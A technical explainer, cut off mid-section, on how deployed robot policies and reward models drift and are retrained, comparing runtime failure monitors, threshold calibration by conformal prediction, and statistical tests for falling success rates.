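# Updating reward models and policies in deployed robots as performance drifts

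## What a deployed robot learns from and what can drift

Updating a deployed robot means retraining its learned controller, and the learned model that scores its work, after the robot has started its job. A robot that works well on its first day may get worse as cameras shift on their mounts, gripper pads wear smooth, new products arrive, and engineers install new software. Performance drift is any change over time in a robot's true success rate, whatever the cause. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) attributes the unreliability of such robots to open-ended variety in the world, conditions that differ from the training data, and small errors that compound as the robot acts.

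The usual remedy is a loop in which monitors detect failures, engineers use those signals to retrain the robot, and the robot goes back to work. But the monitors and the scoring model are usually learned too, so whatever degrades the controller can also degrade them.

### The parts of the system

A policy is the learned controller that turns camera images, joint readings and an instruction into motor commands, often in groups called action chunks. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* (2026) writes this as $(a_t,\ldots,a_{t+H-1})=\pi(o_t,\ell)$, where $o_t$ is the observation at time $t$, $\ell$ is the instruction and $H$ is the number of actions in the chunk. Each action there has seven numbers, of which six specify how the gripper moves and turns and the seventh specifies whether it opens or closes. Given "put the cup on the tray", a policy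 might return a chunk that moves the gripper a few centimetres towards the cup. The robot finishes the chunk before the policy receives another image.

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that engineers build by taking a model pretrained on images and text from the internet and training it on recordings of robots at work. OpenVLA, an open-source example, has 7 billion parameters and was trained on about 970,000 robot demonstrations. One VLA can accept different instructions, such as "fold the shirt" and "open the drawer", with no change to its weights.

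An episode is one attempt at a task, from the start to success, failure or a time limit. For a coffee robot, each attempt to make an espresso is one episode.

A reward model is a learned function that scores how well an episode, or a moment in it, fulfils the task. The score depends on the task as much as on the scene. *Robots Need More Than VLAs & World Models* (Karcini, Mehrban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cup resting on a table. A robot told to put the cup down has succeeded, a robot told to lift it has failed, and for a robot told to open a drawer, the cup is irrelevant. The simplest reward model is a success detector, which looks at the end of the episode and outputs only whether the cup is where it should be.

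Two more quantities turn a verdict on a whole episode into a verdict on single actions. The value function $V(o_t)$ is the total reward that the policy can expect from this moment to the end. The advantage of an action is how much better things went than the value function predicted:

$$A(o_t,a_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_t+\cdots+r_{t+N-1}+V(o_{t+N})\right]-V(o_t)$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $N$ is the number of steps between the two value estimates. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) trained a value function to predict the number of steps left until success, on a scale from −1 to 0, where 0 means the task is finished. Suppose a shirt-folding task allows 1,000 steps, so each step has a reward of −0.001. The value is now −0.40, or a predicted 400 steps to go. Fifty steps later, the collar lies flat and the value is −0.30. The advantage is −0.05 − 0.30 + 0.40 = +0.05, because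 the robot cut the predicted steps remaining by 100 in only 50 steps. If a sleeve had slipped and the value had fallen to −0.45, the advantage would have been −0.10, and training would steer the policy away from those actions.

In an intervention, a person takes over or corrects the robot during an episode. If two flattened cardboard boxes stick together, for example, an operator can take over, peel them apart and hand control back. The training data then includes an example of the right correction at the point where the policy needed one.

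The remaining terms describe how good a detector is. A failure monitor is a model that checks each episode as it runs and raises an alarm if it predicts failure. If 20 of 100 cup-placing episodes fail and the monitor raises an alarm in 15 of them, its true-positive rate is 75%. If it also raises an alarm in 8 of the 80 successes, its false-positive rate is 10%. For a failure monitor, the false-positive rate is also the false-alarm rate. Both rates depend on where engineers set the alarm threshold. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the threshold, is the chance that the monitor scores a random failure above a random success, and random guessing would give 0.5. If two failed episodes score 0.9 and 0.4 and three successful ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

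### How the loop runs

The loop begins with the incumbent, the policy now in service, which generates a record of each episode it runs. The monograph *Physical AI* (Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) recommends that each record include the observation, the intended action, the response the robot measured, the hardware and software configuration, any intervention and the verified outcome. The configuration is easy to leave out, but without it nobody can later tell whether a failure came from the policy or from a faulty gripper.

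A judge of success, which may be a person, a scale under the tray or a success detector, uses the records to label each episode. A drift detector takes the labels in order and compares the recent success rate with an earlier one. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which covers testing robot policies before and after release, recommends a moving window of 100 work cycles, with a warning when success declines by 5% and a critical alert at 10%.

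The people who maintain the reward model receive an alarm along with the suspect episodes. They check labels, retrain the model on the corrections and use it to rescore the stored episodes. Training the policy on the rescored episodes, from one robot or a fleet, produces a candidate to replace the incumbent policy. The candidate then runs held-out trials, which are test episodes not used in its training. If it does well enough, it goes into service and its first episodes start the next round. Otherwise, the incumbent stays in service.

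*Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) shows candidates being both accepted and rejected on physical robots. On one task, the candidate passed its check and held-out success rose from 35% to 70%. On another, the candidate failed several evaluation trials, so the system kept the incumbent and success stayed at 40%. Each task had only 20 held-out tests, so the improvement from 7 successes to 14 is encouraging but imprecise.

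Real systems often leave stages out. The method of Amin and colleagues collects episodes with outcome labels and optional interventions, retrains the value function, and then retrains the policy. It has no drift detector, and its reward comes from human feedback on outcomes. It still more than doubled throughput on some of the hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate, and the robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

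Karcini and colleagues argue that the loop also has to match each error to the component that needs updating. A poor action calls for a policy update, but if the reward model scored a success as a failure, the reward model needs the update, and retraining the policy on that error would do harm. They propose this sorting but don't test it, and it is hard to do because the two cases look identical from the labels alone.

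### Five things that can change

The sorting problem is easiest to see with numbers. Call the true success rate $p$. The rate that a success detector reports is

$$m = p\cdot \mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\cdot \mathrm{FPR}$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the detector accepts and FPR is the share of real failures that it wrongly accepts. Take an imaginary robot that puts a requested cup on a tray. It succeeds 90% of the time, and an overhead camera feeds both the policy and a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%. The table changes one thing at a time.

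| What changes | What happens | True success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The robot works as it did at launch | 90% | 86.5% |
| Camera images | The camera slips; grasps miss, and the detector accepts only 80% of real successes | 60% | 52% |
| The body | Worn pads let cups slide out of the gripper | 70% | 69.5% |
| Tasks and objects | Glass cups arrive; the grasps still work, but the detector misses half of the successes | 90% | 46% |
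| Policy version | After an update the robot places the wrong cup in 20% of episodes; the detector checks only for a cup | 70% | 86.5% |
| Judge of success | A stricter detector accepts only 75% of real successes | 90% | 68.5% |

Worn pads and a stricter detector produce nearly the same reading, but only the worn pads are a fault in the robot. The bad policy update, a wrong-object failure, does not show up in the measurement.

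Camera changes can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. In *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), a policy trained from one camera position succeeded in 91.1% of simulated episodes from that position, but only 16.8% once the camera changed. Training on matched pairs of views raised success after the change to 87.2%. The effect also depends on which camera is changed. In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), covering the wrist camera cut the success rate of a VLA called π0.5 to 2%, while covering the outside camera cut it to 20%. Changes in lighting had little effect.

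In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of change under tighter control. They ran 8,000 pairs of simulated episodes, with identical actions in each pair until one episode was changed. Success rates fell for all fourteen policies, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points. Moving the target or its destination, shifting the camera and adding sensor noise hurt most; new lighting or a new visual theme usually hurt less. These changes happened suddenly in the middle of a task, whereas a camera mount that works loose over weeks would usually be off from the first image of an episode. The figures are therefore more useful as a guide to which changes matter than as a forecast for any real robot.

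A change in the robot's body is harder to catch early than a camera shift. *Probing Invisible Actuation Shifts for Test-time Calibration of Visuomotor Policies* explains that a camera shift alters every image, including the first, but a change in how the arm responds to commands is invisible until the arm moves. The policy therefore commits to its first action chunk with no evidence of the fault. In the pick-and-place results of *ROBOGATE*, for a common research arm, success was down to 50% at a friction coefficient of about 0.49. The resulting advice is to fit rubber-coated grippers, but rubber wears. *Robot-to-Robot Transfer of Public VLA Checkpoints* (2026) describes a more abrupt change, in which a laboratory downloads a released VLA, runs it on a task from its training and gets near-zero success. The cause may be the gripper, arm, camera, base frame, controller or evaluation software.

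Even when a task looks familiar, a change in it can count as drift for one policy and not for another. *Long-WAM* (2026) reports tests of a physical humanoid robot grasping from a conveyor belt, with 20 trials per condition. When the belt sped up from 3.0 to 7.5 centimetres a second, one policy's success rate fell from 75% to zero, while another's fell only from 100% to 90%.

The policy changes with every release. The Shanghai monograph treats what engineers validate as a whole configuration: weights, image preprocessing, action units, controller settings, firmware and the robot's calibration. New weights used with an old action-unit convention can turn a useful correction into an unintended movement. The judge can also change, through a new camera or a retrained model. Several estimates that share one wrong calibration may agree and still be wrong.

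The remedy depends on the cause. A loose mount needs tightening and recalibration, whereas repeated failure on a new shape of bottle cap may justify more demonstrations if the robot observes the cap correctly. According to the monograph, retraining on every deviation risks teaching the policy to compensate for a deteriorating machine. The success rate then recovers for a while, but the worn part stays in service.

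### Freezing the policy or letting it learn

One school of thought is to train a policy, test it, freeze it, and retrain it only when its performance becomes unacceptable. The other is to keep training it after release. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call the first approach "train-then-fix" and argue against it for reinforcement learning, which trains by reward instead of by imitation. Their claim covers what they call measurable deployment, where the agent cannot reach an optimal policy with the capacity and resources it has but still receives a reward signal after release. Under those conditions, they argue, the best agent never stops learning, and a frozen one loses performance between retrainings.

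They name four sources of change after deployment. The agent's own actions change what it encounters next, as when a ride-hailing system sends a driver across town, which changes the next match. The environment changes on its own, as seasons pass or hardware ages. Goals change when managers or regulators want something else. Finally, the agent meets situations that its training didn't cover, because training is finite and the world is more complex than any agent can represent. Even an industrial arm that repeats one task drifts in accuracy as its joints wear.

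Their experiment uses a simplified version of that arm. In the Rusting Pendulum, an agent swings a hinged rod upright while friction at the joint grows over 250,000 steps. Behdin and colleagues compared an agent that kept learning with frozen copies of it, saved every 30,000 steps. Across 30 runs, the later frozen copies did as well as the learning agent when there was no rust, but fell behind when the joint rusted because they had never learned the larger torques needed to move a stiff joint.

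This supports the argument about wear. It leaves out the harder half of the robot's problem, a faulty judge (the last row of the table above), because the simulator computes the reward from the rod's exact angle and speed and the torque applied, and rust does not affect that calculation. The paper's two commercial successes have similarly direct signals. The code-completion tool Cursor Tab learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions, and the ride-hailing company Lyft learns from the outcomes of its matches. The four sources of change do not include a faulty judge. The paper addresses it only in response to objections, where it concedes that a degrading sensor could corrupt the learning signal and restricts its position to signals that "can be trusted".

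One argument for freezing a policy is that engineers can test it at length, list its failure modes and set limits around them. *Physical AI: A Survey of Models, Learning, Systems, and Open Challenges* (2026) points out that safety claims apply to a specific policy, body and set of conditions, and that an update can invalidate these claims, including those about monitor calibration, even if it improves task performance. According to *SafeAdapt* (2026), most methods for updating a policy either provide no formal safety guarantee or verify safety only after the update. SafeAdapt's own guarantee has so far been demonstrated in small grid worlds.

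Updating can also destroy old skills. In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught a VLA five single-arm tasks one after another on a physical robot. At the end its average score was 31.4 out of 100, compared with a single-task baseline of 86.9, and its score on the second task had dropped to zero. Mixing stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the training raised the average to 97.2. Other papers found less forgetting even without this replay, including *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) and *Simple Recipe Works* (2026), which found little or none when reinforcement learning updated a small set of added weights. Zhu and colleagues suspect that simulated benchmarks understate forgetting because their tasks resemble one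 another and may overlap with the pretraining data. That is plausible, but *Simple Recipe Works* also used a different training method, so the comparison doesn't show which factor explains the difference. Either way, replaying old data is an easy precaution on a physical robot.

Behdin and colleagues dispute the claim that freezing a policy is safe. They argue that a frozen policy degrades or people have to step in, and that both carry risks. They are right that a test passed in January is weak evidence about a gripper in June. But checking every update can hinder learning. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, simulated a simple pushing task and found that one kind of statistical check admitted 31.6% of proposed updates after 2,000 test episodes per stage, while a cruder check admitted none. In their closed-loop runs, training on replayed data with no check led to better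 learning than using either check.

The two schools disagree less than their slogans suggest. Behdin and colleagues accept periodic retraining as a legitimate form of continual learning, provided that the system itself decides when to retrain; they object to waiting for a person to notice the need. A loop that freezes each policy between tested updates can meet that condition if its drift detector works and its reward signal is sound. Their example of a difficult case is a robot vacuum cleaner, because instruments can score everything it does in the factory, but feedback in a home is sporadic at best.

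## Detecting failure during a single run

A robot's own data can give some warning of trouble even when people give feedback only sporadically. If a failure monitor raises an alarm, the robot can stop or ask for help before a slipping cup falls and breaks. Engineers can also use the alarms to decide which episodes to look at first.

Most monitors compute a failure score $s_t$ each time the policy produces an action chunk, and raise an alarm the first time the score exceeds a threshold $\delta_t$. A higher score means that failure is more likely. For example, if the threshold is 0.6 and the scores in a cup-placing episode are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, the alarm comes at the fourth check, as the cup starts to slide. With a constant threshold, an episode triggers an alarm only if its highest score exceeds the threshold, which makes it possible to choose the threshold statistically. Monitors differ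 greatly in how they compute the score.

### Probes on the policy's internal features

When a VLA processes an image and an instruction, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called features, and the last layer's features determine the action. *SAFE* (2025) examines whether these features also contain information about failure. In a two-dimensional plot of features from simulated runs of a VLA called π0-FAST, failing episodes from different tasks ended up in the same region. One episode entered that region only when the robot dropped a pot.

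The SAFE monitor is a probe, a small network that takes the features of a larger one whose weights stay fixed. In one version, a two-layer network $g$ turns the features $e_\tau$ at each step into a single number, a function $\sigma$ squeezes that number between 0 and 1, and the score is the running total:

$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma(g(e_\tau))$$

Training needs only one label per episode. It pushes the running total up at every step of a failed episode and down at every step of a successful one. A second version uses an LSTM, a network with a memory of earlier steps, instead of a running total.

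On a physical arm, SAFE collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks, trained the probe on ten tasks and held out three. The AUROC was 0.87 on new episodes of the training tasks but only 0.64 on the unseen tasks. In simulation the average drop was much smaller, from 0.81 to 0.78. SAFE suggests that failures in the more varied physical tasks may have less in common, and its plot of features from those tasks shows no clear failure region. An AUROC of 0.64 was better than every alternative tested, but it would give an operator little help with a new task.

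Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, object to the way SAFE uses its labels. If a robot grasps a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE's training treats the good grasp as part of the failure. Their monitor, Hide-and-Seek, also learns from one label per episode, but it compares the highest score in a failed episode, $s^f$, with the highest in a successful one, $s^s$:

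$$L=\max\left(0,\; m-\max_t s^f_t+\max_t s^s_t\right)$$

Here $m$ is the target gap between the two peaks. If $m$ is 0.5 and the peaks are 0.6 and 0.3, the loss is 0.2 and training pushes the peaks further apart. The formula does not specify when the failure happened. A second loss is based on the sharpest rise in score in each failed episode, and it pushes the average score after that rise above the average before it.

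Park and colleagues measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that pass without an alarm, so guessing gives 50%. On unseen tasks with a physical arm, Hide-and-Seek reached 91.4% in one group of tasks and 97.2% in another, compared with 79.7% and 87.8% for SAFE. On unseen tasks in VLABench, a simulated benchmark, it reached only 71.3%, compared with 64.1% for SAFE. Performance on unseen tasks probably depends on how much they resemble the familiar ones. The results also support the objection about labels, since balanced accuracy fell by about 19 points when Park and colleagues gave every step its episode's label and kept the rest of the set-up the same.

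A probe also depends on the policy's weights. SAFE needed separate probes for two versions of the same VLA because the versions had different features. Training a probe takes under a minute, but someone has to collect and label episodes from the new policy first, and has to do so repeatedly if the policy keeps being updated.

### Disagreement between successive plans

A robot often executes only part of an action chunk before the policy plans again, so the end of the old plan and the start of the new one cover the same moments. These overlapping parts tend to agree when the task is going well, but a failing policy often keeps changing its plan.

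Agia built this idea into a monitor called Sentinel. Its STAC component has the policy generate many possible chunks at each step, then measures the statistical distance between the new set and the previous one over the timesteps they share. Comparing sets allows for a policy that could reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. The original version used 256 samples, which is impractical for a large VLA. According to *SAFE*, generating even ten samples made π0 1.52 times slower and π0-FAST 2.21 times slower.

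Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, use a cheaper score that needs only the plan the policy has already made. They call it action chunk consistency (ACC). For one direction of movement,

$$\text{ACC}_t=\frac{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}|p_i-q_i|}{\max_i q_i-\min_i q_i}$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the gripper positions in the old and new plans, and $K$ is the number of steps that both plans cover. Suppose the old plan moves the gripper to 12, 14, 16 and 18 centimetres. If the new plan has 12.5, 14.5, 16.5 and 18.5, the average gap is 0.5, the range of movement is 6, and the score is 0.08. If the new plan reverses direction, to 12, 10, 8 and 6, the average gap is 6 and the score is 1. Dividing by the range makes a small disagreement count for more during slow, precise work.

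The full score averages three directions and sets a minimum for the denominator so that a nearly motionless robot doesn't produce huge values. Because a single change of plan is normal, the score gives each new reading a weight of only one tenth, which delays the alarm.

ACC outperformed STAC on nearly all of the physical tasks. Seligmann and colleagues scored the monitors from 0 to 1, using a measure that summarises, over all thresholds, what share of alarms are correct and what share of failures the monitor catches. STAC's scores were erratic. With the VLA X-VLA, it scored 1.00 on a group of simulated tasks but 0.18 on a physical task with a drawer.

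### Distance from familiar data

Some robots fail without any erratic movement, so VLA-FAIL has a second score for unfamiliar situations. Seligmann and colleagues run the policy once over its training data and compute the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the last-layer features. For new features $f$, the score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

$$d^2=(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)$$

This is distance in units of normal variation. For a single feature with a mean of 5, a value of 8 scores 9 if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if it is 3.

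VLAs such as π0.5 and X-VLA start each plan from random noise, which changes their features even when the image stays the same. VLA-FAIL therefore uses the same noise every time it computes this score. It also keeps separate statistics for each position in the action chunk and takes the largest distance. Preparing the statistics took about an hour for one task. It also requires the policy's training data, which a company that downloads a VLA may not have.

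Consistency and distance are better at detecting different failures. On a physical task with blocks, using π0.5, ACC scored 0.95 on the measure above and distance scored 0.73. On the drawer task, using X-VLA, distance did better, scoring 0.90 to ACC's 0.83. Distance tended to detect when a robot kept repeating the same attempt. VLA-FAIL raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold.

Another monitor, FIPER, checks for both unfamiliar scenes and uncertain actions. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) argue that a policy can often handle a new scene, so novelty alone should not trigger an alarm. FIPER measures novelty with two networks. One is random and frozen, and the other is trained to reproduce its outputs on images from successful episodes, so the outputs match on familiar images and diverge on unfamiliar ones. FIPER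 measures uncertainty by sampling many action chunks and estimating their entropy. The entropy is low if the samples cluster around a few clear choices, such as grasping a cup from above or from the side, even when those choices are far apart, and high if there is no clear choice. FIPER adds up each score over a short window and raises an alarm only if both totals are too high.

Römer and colleagues tested both ways of combining the scores, with the same kind of constant threshold. Requiring both warnings caught 59% of failures and raised false alarms in 13% of successful runs. Accepting either warning caught 93% of failures but raised false alarms in 57% of successful runs. The second rule may still suit a robot that works beside people or handles expensive glassware.

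Neither rule detects a failure if both scores look normal. Seligmann and colleagues note that VLA-FAIL can therefore miss a policy that confidently stops or one that ignores its instruction. For example, a robot that smoothly puts the wrong cup on the tray could easily pass both checks.

### Judging progress from images

Detecting that a robot has picked the wrong cup requires comparing the scene with the instruction. Sentinel's second component, a vision-language model that answers questions about the robot's camera images, could do this. Sentinel uses STAC to detect erratic movement and the vision-language model to detect when a robot moves steadily but makes no progress.

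These models are slow. Park and colleagues tested one with 8 billion parameters, which took 2.343 seconds per check, compared with 0.001 seconds for Hide-and-Seek. Its balanced accuracy was also lower, at 71.2% against 84.3%. They flagged a whole episode if the model answered "failure" on any image, which makes false alarms more likely, so a less sensitive rule might have narrowed the accuracy gap. It would not have shortened the delay, and two seconds is too long when a cup is already slipping from the robot's grip.

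*ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) predicts the result of an action before the robot performs it. It first trains a detector to compress the camera images into a short list of numbers and turn those into a risk score. During training, the target score is 0 throughout a successful episode and rises steadily from 0 to 1 over a failed one. A second network, a small world model, uses the compressed images and the planned actions to predict what the compressed images will be after those actions. The detector then scores this prediction. ReAP raises an alarm if the risk score is too high for either the present or the predicted future.

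The predictions use the planned actions. When Liu and colleagues replaced those actions with ones from another episode of the same task, balanced accuracy fell from 76.4% to 66.5%. Prediction also led to earlier warnings. With OpenVLA in simulation, the detector alone raised its alarm after 45% of a failed episode on average, while the complete monitor did so after 33%, counting a missed failure as 100%.

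With π0.5 on a physical robot, ReAP's balanced accuracy was 71% for folding cloth, 90% for stacking plates and 80% for picking cubes. Liu and colleagues trained it on successes and failures they collected for each of those tasks, so the results don't show how well it would work on other tasks. The detector receives camera images without the instruction, so if customers sometimes ask for the red cup and sometimes for the blue one, it can't detect when the robot has placed the wrong cup.

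| Monitor | What the score uses | Needs recorded failures | Added time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | Features inside the policy | Yes | Under 1 ms |
| Hide-and-Seek | Features inside the policy | Yes | About 1 ms |
| STAC | Many sampled plans | No | 157 ms |
| VLA-FAIL | The current plan and features inside the policy | No | 1 to 3 ms |
| FIPER | Novelty of images and many sampled plans | No | 158 ms |
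| ReAP | Camera images and planned actions | Yes | 14 ms |

Liu and colleagues timed STAC, FIPER and ReAP with π0.5, a policy that takes 67 milliseconds per plan without a monitor. The other monitors' developers timed their own systems on different graphics cards, so only large differences between the times mean much.

Accuracy is even harder to compare between papers. Two teams tested the running-total version of SAFE with OpenVLA on the same simulated benchmark. Liu and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, while Park and colleagues measured 82.3% on familiar tasks and 77.5% on unseen ones. The teams divided the episodes differently and used different ranges of thresholds.

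### Setting the threshold

A threshold that is too low keeps stopping a robot that is doing fine, and one that is too high lets failures through. Conformal prediction is a way to choose it from successful episodes alone. Engineers run $n$ successful episodes, note the highest score in each, and sort these peaks from smallest to largest. For a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest peak, where

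$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. With many episodes this is simply the $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of the peaks, the value that a share $1-\alpha$ of them don't exceed.

The argument for it assumes that the next successful episode is exchangeable with the calibration episodes, meaning that any order of the $n+1$ episodes is equally likely. The new peak is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places in the ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it lands above the $k$-th calibration peak, which leaves $n+1-k$ places:

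$$P(\text{false alarm})\le\frac{n+1-k}{n+1}\le\alpha$$

Suppose engineers record 20 successful cup-placing episodes and want at most 10% false alarms. Then $k=\lceil 21\times 0.9\rceil=19$. If the three highest peaks are 0.52, 0.58 and 0.81, the threshold is 0.58, and the chance of a false alarm is at most 2/21, or 9.5%. For a target of 5%, $k$ is 20 and the threshold rises to 0.81. Because a single unusual episode now determines the threshold, a failure that peaks at 0.7 goes undetected.

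Seligmann and colleagues had this problem with 20 calibration episodes and a 5% target for false alarms. On the block task with X-VLA, their distance score alone caught only 7% of failures, and they warn that a single outlier in such a small set can cause results like this. Römer and colleagues had only ten episodes for each physical task. With ten, the lowest false-alarm rate that can be guaranteed by this argument is 1/11, or 9.1%.

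The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. If the episodes are independent, about 7% of sets of 20 episodes would give a threshold whose real false-alarm rate is above 20%, even though the target is 10%. Collecting more calibration episodes would reduce this risk, and successful episodes are usually easy to collect.

Combining scores can also change the bound. If an alarm requires both scores to cross their thresholds, as in FIPER, the limit stays at $\alpha$. If either is enough, the false alarms can add up to $2\alpha$, so VLA-FAIL's two 5% thresholds should allow at most about 10%. Although the test was small, false alarms occurred in 33% of successful episodes on the drawer task with π0.5, well above that limit.

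A threshold can also vary over the episode, which helps if scores normally rise during a difficult grasp. SAFE fits a band to whole successful episodes, which keeps the same bound on false alarms. Seligmann and colleagues chose a constant threshold because some of their episodes lasted much longer than others. Römer and colleagues also tried setting the threshold from a separate quantile at each step. This has no such bound, since every step is another chance of a false alarm. It gave FIPER its best detection rate, 91%, but with false alarms in 35% of successful episodes.

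### Missed failures and changed conditions

The conformal bound applies only to successful episodes, so a monitor that never raises an alarm satisfies it while missing every failure. On a physical task called Mixer, VLA-FAIL raised no false alarms with π0.5 but caught only a third of the failures. Römer and colleagues point out that a similar guarantee for failures would require failure data, which they avoid because collecting it can endanger the robot and its surroundings.

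Even a monitor that meets its target can be a nuisance. Suppose a robot runs 200 episodes a day, and 180 would succeed if uninterrupted. A monitor with a 10% false-alarm rate stops 18 of those. If it also catches 80% of the 20 failures, it raises 16 correct alarms, so more than half of its 34 alarms are false.

The exchangeability assumption fails if the robot gets a new task, the camera slips or engineers install a new policy. SAFE set thresholds on familiar tasks and applied them to unseen ones, and false alarms exceeded the target in three of five test settings. Those tests did not include months of wear on the robot. Some monitors keep learning after deployment to follow such changes. Counting failures over weeks requires different statistics.

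### Why elapsed time looks like a good predictor

The simulator for LIBERO, a common robot benchmark, ends an episode as soon as the robot succeeds but runs a failing episode to the time limit. Suppose successes take between 150 and 300 steps and the limit is 500. A monitor that only counts steps gives every failure a peak score of 500 and every success at most 300, so its AUROC is 1 even though it uses no information about the robot. In practice, it is a timeout that triggers after step 300. If the robot drops a cup at step 50, the alarm comes about 250 steps later.

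A running total like SAFE's can rely on the same shortcut. SAFE therefore compared scores in LIBERO at the point when each task's shortest episode ended, and ran every physical episode of a task for the same time whether it succeeded or not. Römer and colleagues compared running totals with sums over a short window. Running totals could be more accurate, but their alarms came much later, and they worked best on tasks where failures lasted far longer than successes. Römer and colleagues concluded that the totals detected failures mainly by their length.

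A high accuracy score is therefore of little use unless we also know when the alarm came. In Liu and colleagues' tests with OpenVLA, FIPER had a balanced accuracy of 81%, but on average it detected failures 81% of the way through the episode, again counting misses as 100%.

Very early alarms can mislead too. In one simulated setting, SAFE predicted 40% of failures after the first step. The robot had barely moved, so the probe was probably responding to a hard task or an awkward starting position rather than a mistake. That information is still useful before the robot begins.

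### Training and calibrating on altered scenes

One way to handle changed conditions is to create some of them in advance. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) keep SAFE's general design but use more varied data. In simulation, they added distracting objects that didn't block the task and reworded each instruction in three ways. On a physical robot, they used clutter, new objects, different layouts and altered instructions. Because the policy's actions might change in each altered setting, they ran it again there and used the new episodes both to train the probe and to set the threshold.

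They then tested the monitors under deliberately different conditions, which on the physical robot included new tasks and lighting. Their main measure is the area under a curve of detection rate against false-alarm rate, plotted using the thresholds for nine values of $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 0.9. Higher is better, but a monitor that always raises an alarm scores 0, so a score of 0.5 does not mean chance performance and the scores aren't comparable with the AUROC figures above.

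| Test | SAFE | Altered scenes in training | Altered scenes in calibration | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, π0 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Simulation, OpenVLA | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Physical robot, π0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| Physical robot, π0-FAST | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.67 |

Using altered scenes for both purposes gave the best result in all four tests, though often by a small margin. The results were weaker on the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures caught. For π0 on the physical robot, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, but raising an alarm in every episode would have scored 0.73 because most of those episodes failed. A monitor that always raises an alarm would be useless, but a score of 0.54 still means that many alarms were wrong or many failures were missed. Using altered scenes only in training scored slightly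 higher, at 0.58.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also found that a probe trained in simulation and calibrated on physical episodes could beat one trained on physical episodes, which would mean staging far fewer failures. They claim that altered scenes bring the calibration data closer to what the robot will encounter, but not that this restores exchangeability. Engineers still have to guess which changes are coming, and some, such as six months of wear on a gripper, are much harder to stage than a cluttered table.

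## Detecting a falling success rate across many runs

A robot that succeeds in 90% of episodes will sometimes fail several times in close succession by chance. If it drops three cups in an afternoon, the cause may be worn gripper pads or just bad luck. Engineers need a rule for deciding when a series of failures is too unlikely to attribute to chance.

We assume for now that every success and failure label is correct, although in practice wrong labels can hide a decline or make one appear when there is none. The example throughout is a robot that tries to put cups on a tray 200 times a day. Its true success rate falls from 90% to 80%, so its failure rate doubles.

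### Counting failures in a fixed batch

The simplest test is to choose a number of episodes in advance, count the failures, and raise an alarm if there are too many. The number depends on the size of the fall, the acceptable chance of a false alarm ($\alpha$), and the power, which is the chance of detecting a real fall of that size. NIST's *Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives a formula for a one-sided test, which looks only for a rise in failures:

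$$N \ge \left(\frac{z_{\alpha}\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_{\text{power}}\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the failure rates before and after the fall, and the $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% power they are 1.645 and 0.842, so

$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.645\times 0.3+0.842\times 0.4}{0.1}\right)^2 = 68.9$$

and the test needs 69 episodes. For 90% power it needs 102.

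The formula slightly underestimates the number of episodes needed because it treats the count of failures as continuous. An exact calculation for 69 episodes shows that an alarm set at 12 or more failures has a 75% chance of detecting the fall and a 4% chance of going off when the success rate hasn't fallen. Setting the alarm at 11 raises the chance of a false alarm to 8%. NIST's correction for treating the count as continuous adds ten episodes, for a total of 79.

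Smaller falls take much longer to detect. By the same formula, a fall from 90% to 85% takes about 253 episodes to detect, before the correction. The cup robot runs that many in just over a day, but a robot that does five long jobs a day would need seven weeks.

Each repeat of the test also adds another chance of a false alarm. For this reason, *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (Gomon, Fiocco and colleagues, 2023), which covers the monitoring of death rates in hospitals, advises against applying a one-off test to one period after another. The moving window of 100 cycles that *ROBOGATE* recommends has this problem. If its warning means a fall of five percentage points, a healthy robot with a 90% success rate triggers it in 7% of windows. Over ten separate windows, or five days' work, the chance of at least one false warning is 53%. For the critical alert, at ten points, the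 chance of a false alarm is only 0.2% per window.

### Keeping a running score

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from 1954 that updates a score after every episode:

$$S_n=\max(0,\;S_{n-1}+W_n)$$

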